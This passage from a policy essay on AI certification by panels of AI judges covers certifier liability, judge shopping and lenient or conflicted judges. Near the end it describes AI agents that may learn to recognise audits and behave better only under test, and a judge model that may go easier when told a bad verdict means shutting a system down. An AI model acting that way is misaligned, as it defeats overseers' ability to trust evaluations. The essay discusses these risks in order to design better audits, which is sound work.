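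Since PIP had no money left, many of the women sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German who had her implants removed in 2012, asked for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body's duties were.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the final users of devices, but that national law governs when those users can claim damages. The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's claim that June because TÜV had not breached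 its duties on the facts before the court.

In 2020, the same German court ruled on a health insurer's claim that TÜV should repay what the insurer had spent on removing implants. The court held that a notified body that culpably breaches its duties can owe damages to patients, because the rules it broke were meant to protect them. It sent the case back for a lower court to examine TÜV's conduct.

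French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found that it was in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court set the appeal ruling aside in 2018. In 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to make provisional payments of €60 million to some 20,000 women. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in a case brought by about 2,700 other women. TÜV maintained throughout that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it too.

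### What a certifier owes to strangers

The women had no contract with TÜV, just as the purchasing agent's buyers have none with its certifier. The European rulings support three duties for a certifier towards such people: doing the checks the scheme requires, doing them carefully, and investigating further when something looks wrong. They don't make the certifier a guarantor of the product.

A Californian court had earlier made a similar distinction in *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969). A woman who had slipped in new shoes sued the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The court let her claim that the publisher had been careless in vouching for the shoes, but refused to hold it liable without fault.

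For an AI panel, the duty to investigate warning signs could matter most. Suppose eight members approve the purchasing agent and the ninth objects that two log files show different payment totals. The quorum is met, but the certifier now has a written warning. If it issues the certificate without investigating the discrepancy, a court could reasonably find it negligent, even though the vote followed the rules. A certifier might therefore prefer not to record dissent, so the scheme must require it to do so.

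AI also changes which checks it is reasonable to skip. Reading every invoice in a factory would have taken TÜV weeks, whereas a model can compare thousands of invoices with production figures overnight. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most tugs had no such radios, but the court held the owners liable because reliable sets were cheap. The same reasoning could apply to a certifier that omits a cheap AI check, even if other certifiers omit it too.

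An AI developer could deceive a certifier much as PIP did when it hid its drums, by showing the certifier one version of its agent and selling another. Since the PIP scandal, European medical-device rules have required an unannounced audit at least once every five years. AI certifiers can check much more often. For example, they could buy access through an ordinary customer account every week and compare the agent's answers with those of the certified version.

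### Following one false certificate

In the earlier example, a buyer lost €3 million after an all-AI panel certified that the agent never pays an invoice twice. The agent paid twice whenever a supplier sent the same invoice in two formats, which no panel member had tested. Five companies contributed to the false certificate, and each has a defence. The sums below are invented, but they follow a common pattern in which contracts limit claims to roughly the fees paid.

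| Company | Its defence | The most its contract would have it pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | It sold a certified product, and its terms cap claims | €60,000 |
| Certifier | It followed its published procedure, and its contract is with the developer | €50,000 |
| Operator of the panel | It ran the models and the quorum that the certifier specified | €10,000 |
| Provider of the main judge model | It sold a general-purpose model and promised nothing about audits | €1,000 |
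| Accreditor | It attested to the certifier's competence and never saw the agent | Nothing |

Even if all five paid the maximum, the buyer would get €121,000, about 4% of the loss. In practice it would get less, because it has a contract only with the developer. Courts sometimes set such caps aside, especially for gross negligence, and the caps may not apply to a negligence claim by someone outside the contract. But the buyer would first have to finance a lawsuit and prove what went wrong inside other companies' systems.

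Responsibility can also be hard to assign when several models vote on a certificate. If seven of nine votes are enough and all nine models approve, the agent would still have passed if any one of them had voted against it, and each model's operator could truthfully say so. The law can avoid this problem by treating the result as the certifier's own act, no matter whose models voted.

The hardest case would be a panel that runs as a program on a blockchain, with no company behind it. The lack of a company does not always prevent a lawsuit. In 2023, a federal court in California entered judgment against Ooki DAO, a trading platform run by the votes of people who held its digital tokens, after finding that it could be sued as an unincorporated association. People who vote on how an AI panel operates could also face personal liability. But a claim against anonymous members in several countries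 may be worth little to an injured buyer.

### Rules that keep somebody responsible

The certificate should name one person at the certifier who had the power to refuse it. Illinois requires a lead auditor's signature, and since 2017 American accounting firms have had to disclose which partner led the audit of each listed company. A name makes it harder for a firm to blame "the system". But the signatory can also end up taking the blame for a machine they had little control over, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls being a "moral crumple zone". Someone who signs 400 certificates in a 40-hour week has six minutes for each. A scheme should therefore limit how many certificates one person may sign, and the certifier should remain liable alongside the signatory.

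The certifier also has to keep the panel's records: each vote with its reasons, the model versions, the instructions, the evidence and the latest measurements of the panel's error rates. American accounting firms must keep the working papers from audits of listed companies for seven years. A similar period would suit AI certificates, since storage is cheap and some faults take years to surface. If a certifier can't produce the records, the court should presume it was careless, because otherwise a certifier with something to hide would benefit from losing them. The certifier's contract with the model provider should also guarantee that it can rerun retired versions of the models.

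A right of appeal protects applicants from wrong refusals, and both the AI Act and ISO/IEC 17065 provide for one. Buyers have no equivalent right. They can complain, but the certifier has little reason to hurry when a complaint threatens one of its clients. An accreditor could give anyone who suffers a loss under a certificate the right to an independent review of the records by a set deadline. The review would spare the buyer much of the cost of finding out what happened, though it would not award damages.

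None of these rules guarantees that there will be money to pay a claim. In the PIP cases, the manufacturer's insurance also fell short, because it covered only women who had received their implants in France. In 2020, the EU Court of Justice held that EU law did not prevent this restriction, so a German patient could not use EU law to claim from the French insurer. Compulsory insurance has to specify whom it protects, where and for how much.

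### Should certifiers pay even when they were careful?

Under strict liability, a certifier would pay for the harm a false certificate caused even if it had done everything properly. Supporters can argue that the certifier chose the assessors and knows their error rates, while a buyer would struggle to prove negligence because there is no settled standard for how a reasonable AI panel behaves.

Strict liability would also reward accuracy. In the market of 1,000 applicants, 20 of the strict certifier's 893 certificates were wrong, compared with 80 of the lax one's 953. Suppose one wrong certificate in ten leads to €5 million of harm. The strict certifier would owe about €11,000 per certificate on average, and the lax one about €42,000. The lax certifier would have to charge about €31,000 more, and buyers would see the difference in the price. If certifiers were liable only for carelessness,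 and both had followed the usual procedure, neither would owe anything.

The main objection to strict liability is that certifiers would stop offering certificates. Credit rating agencies did something similar in 2010, after a US law, the Dodd-Frank Act, removed a rule that had shielded them from liability for ratings quoted in the prospectuses of new bonds. The large agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Public sales of new bonds backed by car loans and similar debts depended on those quotations, so these sales stalled almost at once. Within days the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the requirement to include ratings, and it later made the suspension indefinite. The agencies faced a milder rule than strict liability, since they could have defended themselves by proving that they had investigated reasonably.

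British judges took the objection seriously in the case of the *Nicholas H*, a ship that sank after a surveyor let it sail with temporary repairs. The surveyor worked for a classification society, which inspects ships and certifies their condition, and the cargo's owners sued the society for about $5.7 million. In 1995 the House of Lords held that the society owed them no duty of care even if the surveyor had been negligent. One reason was that such claims would add another layer of insurance to a trade in which shipowners and cargo owners had already divided the risk. The argument is weaker for AI because most buyers have not divided the risk with developers in a comparable way.

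AI certifiers also have more reason to fear strict liability than laboratories that test steel. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. On the same assumptions, a certifier that caught only 22% of unfit systems would owe about €40,000 per certificate, however conscientious it was. It might refuse every applicant who was hard to assess, or certify only trivial claims. The least scrupulous firms might stay in the market, each operating as a company with no assets to lose.

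Insurance can solve that last problem only if insurers are willing to sell it. Take 1,000 certificates that each have a 1% chance per year of leading to a €1 million claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects claims of €10 million a year, and they will exceed €20 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the certificates depend on one judge model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a blind spot in it triggers all 1,000 claims at once, the average is still €10 million, but one year in 100 costs €1 billion. Few insurers would accept that risk for a premium based on the average. They would cap the cover or demand a more varied panel of judge models, and that pressure on certifiers would be useful.

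A mixed rule seems better than either extreme. A certifier can avoid certain errors entirely, such as naming the wrong version, reporting tests it never ran or counting a missing vote as an approval. It should pay for these without any proof of fault, up to an insured limit printed on the certificate. For wrong judgments, such as "no hidden goals", it should pay unless it can prove from its own records that it took care. The rating agencies' reaction suggests that even this liability for judgments could drive certifiers away, so the limit matters here too.

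The developer should be liable first, since it built the system and earns the most from it. A new EU directive moves partly in this direction by making manufacturers of software, including AI, liable without fault for products they put on the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't list certifiers among the liable parties, and it covers only harm to individuals, such as injury and damage to private property. A company that loses €3 million through its purchasing agent can't claim under the directive and still has to rely on its contract with the developer or prove that the certifier was negligent.

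## Failures that AI certifiers share with human certification bodies

Long before AI, certifiers issued false certificates for a few recurring reasons. Clients chose lenient assessors, products performed well only during the test, and assessors depended on the companies they assessed or reviewed documents instead of inspecting the product. Readers also sometimes took an accurate certificate to mean more than it did. All of these failures can also occur with an AI panel. AI makes several of them worse, but it also makes some easier to detect.

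### Shopping for a lenient assessor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. A bank could show a planned deal to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, hear which rating each was likely to give, and pay only the agencies it picked. An agency that was stricter than its competitors lost the fee. The agencies also gave banks access to their rating models, so a bank could adjust a deal until it barely qualified for the top rating, triple-A. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated for the US government, found that Moody's gave this rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

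AI developers have a similar motive. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, part of a report by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, quotes the Center for Democracy and Technology's warning that developers may be reluctant to hire truly independent and rigorous auditors.

Shopping among human firms takes weeks, and the number of firms is limited. If an AI certifier lets applicants choose the judge model and its instructions, an applicant can try a hundred combinations in an evening. Suppose the purchasing agent deserves 70 points out of 100 and needs 80 to pass, and that scores from different combinations are independent and follow a bell curve centered on 70 with a standard deviation of 5. Each combination then has a 2.3% chance of passing the agent. The applicant needs only one pass, and the chance of getting at least one is 7% with three combinations and 90%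 with a hundred. Combinations that share a model will give similar scores, which lowers the 90% figure.

AI judges differ widely in leniency. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that handle images and text graded all of each other's conversations. The harshest judge gave an average score of 0.404 and the most lenient gave 0.720. Changing the judge moved a score about as much as changing the model under test. If the pass mark were 0.6, the average model would fail with the harshest judge and pass with the most lenient.

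*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had three judges score about 450 transcripts from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.5's scores averaged 4.06 and GPT-5.2's averaged 3.43, even though the two largely agreed on which responses were better. The certifier therefore has to set a separate pass mark for each judge, using cases with known answers, instead of relying on a single mark in the standard.

In June 2008, the three main credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge banks for preliminary reviews even if the banks then hired a competitor. AI certification needs a stronger rule against shopping for a favorable result, because another attempt at certification costs so little. The standard should fix the pool of AI judges, their instructions and their pass marks before anyone applies. The certifier should draw judges from the pool at random, publish the number of attempts, and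 log every assessment so that others can check both the draw and the count.

To spot lenient certifiers, outsiders can look for scores that cluster just above the pass mark, or for certifiers that gain clients as their pass rates rise. An accreditor can do better by running every certifier's panel on the same 200 files and publishing the pass rates, which would expose lenient certifiers within days. The same comparison among human firms would require each firm to carry out 200 full assessments.

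### Assessors who depend on the company they assess

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. In a company survey that year, 39% of responding employees who did this kind of work had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

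The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that pushed its nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

Outside assessors can also depend on developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations, which makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies whose products they evaluate. Other ties are harder to see. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, for requiring evaluators to say only whether they *currently* work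 for the developer or a direct competitor. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator who was discussing a job with the company could still truthfully answer "no". The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous 48 months.

Evaluators also face pressure to protect their access, since a developer may not show its next model to an evaluator who wrote a harsh report. This risk is more serious for some evaluators than for others. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the organisation's existence.

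An assessment that uses a panel of commercial models as judges also depends on the companies that sell them. If one of those companies also built the purchasing agent, it could change its model's behaviour, price or terms of use during the assessment. A competitor's model might instead judge the agent too harshly.

Human assessors can already have financial ties to a competitor of the company they assess. Bak-Coleman notes that OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026, and that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. The Forum's rules would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the assessment. Nothing in the public announcements indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

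### How AI judges grade their own family

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Knowing which model wrote an answer did not explain the bias, so removing the names would probably not eliminate it. Five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, a range of 1.25 positions, so a model that judged alone could move itself from the bottom of that group almost to the top. On a panel of eight, the same bias moves a model's average rank by only about 0.15.

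*Composition, Not Conversation* separated this bias from general leniency with a simple calculation:

self-preference = grade the judge gives itself − its average grade from all judges − average grade it gives to all models + overall average.

If a judge's grades average 0.66, its own work averages 0.50 and the overall average is 0.56, its expected grade for itself is 0.60. If it gives itself 0.63, its self-preference is 0.03, or 3 points. Self-preference was positive for all eleven models and averaged 2.6 points. It was largest for the weakest model, at 12.9 points.

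The average own-family advantage of 2.6 points is small next to the 32 points between the harshest and most lenient judges. *Re-Search* (2026) found a similar pattern with three judges: each rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two did, while one judge rated every model about 1.2 points higher. In these experiments, an applicant would gain far more from a generally lenient judge than from a judge in its own family.

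Not every study finds that AI judges favour models from their own family. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, the Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points above the others, but GPT-5.2 put them 0.39 points ahead and Gemini 3 Pro 0.35, so the lead was probably deserved. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. It still used the lower of two judges' scores on each example, so that neither judge could inflate a result alone. A certifier could easily do the same, though it would not help if both judges were lenient.

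The judges in all these experiments graded answers, whereas a certifier's judge helps decide whether another AI system can stay on sale. It might be more lenient if it reads that a bad verdict will lead the developer to shut the system down. The certifier can test for this by giving the panel the same file with and without a sentence about the consequences and comparing the verdicts.

Bak-Coleman cites a sensible conflict-of-interest rule from the American heart associations that write treatment guidelines. Panel members with ties to a company may discuss a product that competes with one of the company's own, but may not vote on it. Under a similar rule, models from the developer or its direct competitors could search for faults but not vote on the certificate, and somebody else would verify the faults they found. Nearly every company with a strong judge model also sells AI systems, so a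 certifier may have to choose between a strong judge with a conflict and a weaker one without. It should test both on seeded faults before deciding.

Dependence is worse with AI in one respect, because a single supplier can influence many certifiers at once. But self-preference is easier to measure in models than in people, because eleven models can all grade the same work, while no airline regulator could have eleven teams certify every aircraft. A certifier's refusal to name its judge models, their makers or its own funders is a warning sign for outsiders.

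### Products that behave for the test

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

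In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides. They found this by fitting cars with portable equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. Repeating the official test would never have exposed the excess emissions.

AI systems that recognise audits can behave differently during them, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The problem is worse with AI because nobody has to plan it. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software, which left evidence in the code, but a model may learn during training to treat tests differently without anyone at the developer knowing. NIST, the American standards institute, is launching a voluntary programme that tests models on unseen data in a closed environment. This reduces the risk that a model has already trained on the test questions, but a model can still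 recognise an unfamiliar question as a test.

The equivalent of the portable equipment is a comparison with records from real use. Suppose the purchasing agent is certified to make fewer than 1 unauthorised payment per 1,000 injection attempts, but customers' logs show 60 in 20,000 attempts, three times the permitted rate. Probably either thieves have found new attacks or the agent is more careful during audits. To find out which, the certifier can rerun the 60 successful attacks in its test environment. If they succeed there too, they are probably new. If the agent resists nearly all of them, the test environment differs from real use in some way that changes the agent's behaviour, and the certifier shouldn't rely on other results from that environment either.

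A certifier can also behave well only when tested, for example by using its most expensive judge model when the accreditor examines it and a cheap one otherwise. This is another reason for accreditors to hide test cases among ordinary applications. Outsiders can ask whether anyone has compared the certified figures for both the subject and the certifier with results in the field.

### Documents in place of inspection

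In August 2012, the Italian certifier RINA certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a standard that covers working conditions and how companies manage them. A Pakistani subcontractor had done the audit. About three weeks later, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. A court later convicted two men of arson, but barred windows and locked exits had kept workers from escaping.

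An auditor can confirm from documents that a company has a fire procedure, but has to test the fire doors to know whether they open. Similarly, the breast implant maker PIP had an approved quality system, but that approval gave no assurance about the silicone in its implants. An ISO 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, and readers are mistaken if they take it as proof that the company's AI systems are safe.

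AI makes it more tempting to review documents instead of testing the system, since an AI panel can read a thousand pages of policy in minutes, while testing an AI agent properly takes weeks. AI also makes the documents less informative. Suppose that 90% of fit applicants and 45% of unfit ones used to submit complete and consistent safety documents, so that submitting them doubled the odds that the system was fit. If a language model lets 95% of both groups produce such documents, submitting them no longer changes the odds. Assessors may still find the documents more convincing than before, because they will be better written.

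But a model with access to raw records can check documents far more thoroughly than a person could. If the purchasing agent's policy requires human approval of every payment above €5,000, the panel can search the bank's records for these payments and count those without approval. The evidence has to come from the bank because a developer that lies about its policy can also falsify its logs.

An outsider should look for results that could have gone against the applicant. A report that lists 40 policies and no failed test may mean that the company is excellent or that the assessor only read its documents.

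### Narrow findings read as broad approval

In 2021, the recruitment company HireVue announced that an outside audit had found its hiring assessments to work as advertised on fairness and bias. The audit had covered only assessments for people early in their careers, so the announcement might have reassured a 50-year-old applicant whose assessment had not been audited.

In the same year, New York City passed a law requiring audits of some automated hiring tools. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. They need not cover age or disability, and the law sets no pass mark. An employer could therefore truthfully advertise an independent bias audit of a tool that rejected everybody over 50. Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to their tools. Researchers who checked 391 employers found published audit reports from only 18.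 The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes the law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Cheap AI assessments could add to the confusion. A developer might display twenty certificates that cover small requirements but not the main danger. Buyers will also use AI to summarise certificates, and a summary can easily omit the conditions. But software can enforce a condition that people overlook, such as the €5,000 limit on the purchasing agent's payments.

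Good reports state their limits where readers will find them. UMass Chan Medical School's *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* describes assessments of AI used in medical training. Each report applies to one version, configuration, group of learners and intended use, and includes material limitations and failure patterns along with strengths. Certificates should state their scope and limitations on the first page. Outsiders who can't find what an assessment left out should assume that it left out a lot.

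### Checking every case and repeating every mistake

A human auditor usually works from a sample. Suppose the purchasing agent made 10,000 payments and 50 of them broke a rule. An auditor who examines 60 payments at random has a 26% chance of picking any of the 50. An AI judge that reads all 10,000 and recognises 58% of violations would find 29. If it also raised a false alarm on 1% of the good payments, people would have about 130 alerts to check, which is a few days' work. The judge's advantage over sampling disappears if all 50 violations are of a kind it can't recognise.

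AI assessors also have the advantage that others can repeat their work exactly. An accreditor can give a stored file to the same model repeatedly, whereas two human inspectors who visit a factory a week apart may disagree because the factory has changed. The file has to include everything the model saw, however, because other material can affect its rating. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges changed their ratings of an identical answer when they also saw what other AI agents had written, and the direction of the change varied between judges.

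Accreditors can also give AI assessors hundreds of seeded faults in random order. A human audit team would take years to work through so many cases and would probably guess that it was being tested.

The main disadvantage of an AI certifier is that one flaw can affect every certificate it issues. The rating agencies had this problem too, because they applied the same models to thousands of securities. Standard & Poor's estimated that a triple-A collateralised debt obligation (a complex security often built from mortgage bonds) had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% defaulted, more than 200 times as many. The models assumed mortgage defaults were much less correlated than they turned out to be. On one day in July 2007, Moody's downgraded 399 mortgage securities.

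AI certification could repeat this on a larger scale, because every copy of a judge model has the same weaknesses, while a human certifier's inspectors have different ones. But recovery might be faster, because once someone finds the flaw, the certifier can recheck all its stored files with a corrected panel in a few days. If the files contain no evidence of the fault, the certifier has to run the audits again.

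### Who should choose and pay the assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would oversee auditing firms and accredit them against minimum standards. Developers that opt in would pay fees to fund the audits, but the clearinghouse would assign the auditors, so developers could not shop for a lenient one. This resembles the arrangement that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

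The clearinghouse's main weakness is that joining is voluntary. The developers with the most to hide can stay out, and if too few join, it has neither money nor influence. It could still work if large buyers or insurers insisted on its audits. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue for legally required audits by professionals who follow established standards. This would stop developers from opting out, but it would worsen the shortage of auditors that lawyers already expect in Illinois. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* warns that competition for qualified people may make audits slower and more expensive. Desai adds that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers.

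AI assessors would ease the shortage of assessors, but that doesn't justify accrediting them quickly. Competing bodies already offer credentials for AI auditors, and a certifier that can choose its accreditor can pick a lenient one, just as a client can pick a lenient certifier. A requirement to detect a minimum share of deliberately planted faults would be harder to weaken than a requirement to complete a training course. An accreditor could still cheat by choosing easy faults, so a public body should supply them.

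Political independence is a further concern. The Federation says in its memo that recent Supreme Court decisions will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies and increase partisan influence on them. Partly for this reason, it wants private auditors to do the assessments, but a federal clearinghouse would still choose them. A published random draw would leave officials less room for favouritism. Because many auditors may rent the same judge model, the clearinghouse would have to assign models as well as firms.

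The government could also do some assessments itself. NTIA wants it to build that capacity as a backstop for private auditors. Stein (2024) drew on nine audit regimes in other industries and found that the best division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry.

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The last danger is real, since an early version of California's bill SB 813 would have given developers of certified AI a legal defence against some injury claims. With a choice of certifiers, developers would have had a strong financial incentive to pick a lenient one. Certification should carry no such immunity, at least until certifiers can show how often they are wrong. To guard against the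 other two dangers, standard writers should start from records of actual harm and then look for tests, rather than start from existing tests.

All of these proposals improve the auditors that developers or officials choose. But the researchers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating did not need the company's permission. *Outsider Oversight* reports that outside audits of algorithms have led to lawsuits, recalls and redesigns, but finds that policy proposals focus mostly on audits that the targeted company commissions, pays for and controls. A certification scheme could require developers to let anyone test a certified system through an ordinary account and publish the results. The rule would need to limit what testers may try, because attackers might pose as testers, though attackers can already open accounts without such a rule.

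### A checklist for judging a scheme

An outsider can put these questions to a certifier without seeing its confidential files. A refusal to answer should count as a bad answer.

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the certifier, and who paid it? | A neutral body chose it, and the fee is the same for a pass or a refusal | The applicant chose it after a preview of the result |
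| Who chose the judge models, instructions and pass mark? | The standard fixed them in advance, and a random draw picked the judges | The applicant had a say |
| Who makes the judge models? | The certifier names the makers, and models with a conflict have no vote | The certifier calls this confidential |
| How many attempts did the system need? | The certificate gives the number | Only the successful attempt is public |
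| What did the assessors test themselves? | Numbers of tests and failures, on evidence that did not all come from the developer | A list of policies |
| How many seeded faults does the panel find? | A hit rate on many different faults that were new to it | A list of tools, or a rate of agreement between judges |
| Does the system do as well in use as in the test? | Somebody outside the developer compares the two | Nobody collects results from the field |
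| What did the assessment leave out? | The first page lists it | The reader has to ask for the full report |
| How many other certificates depend on the same judge model? | The number is public, and the accreditor limits it | Nobody knows |
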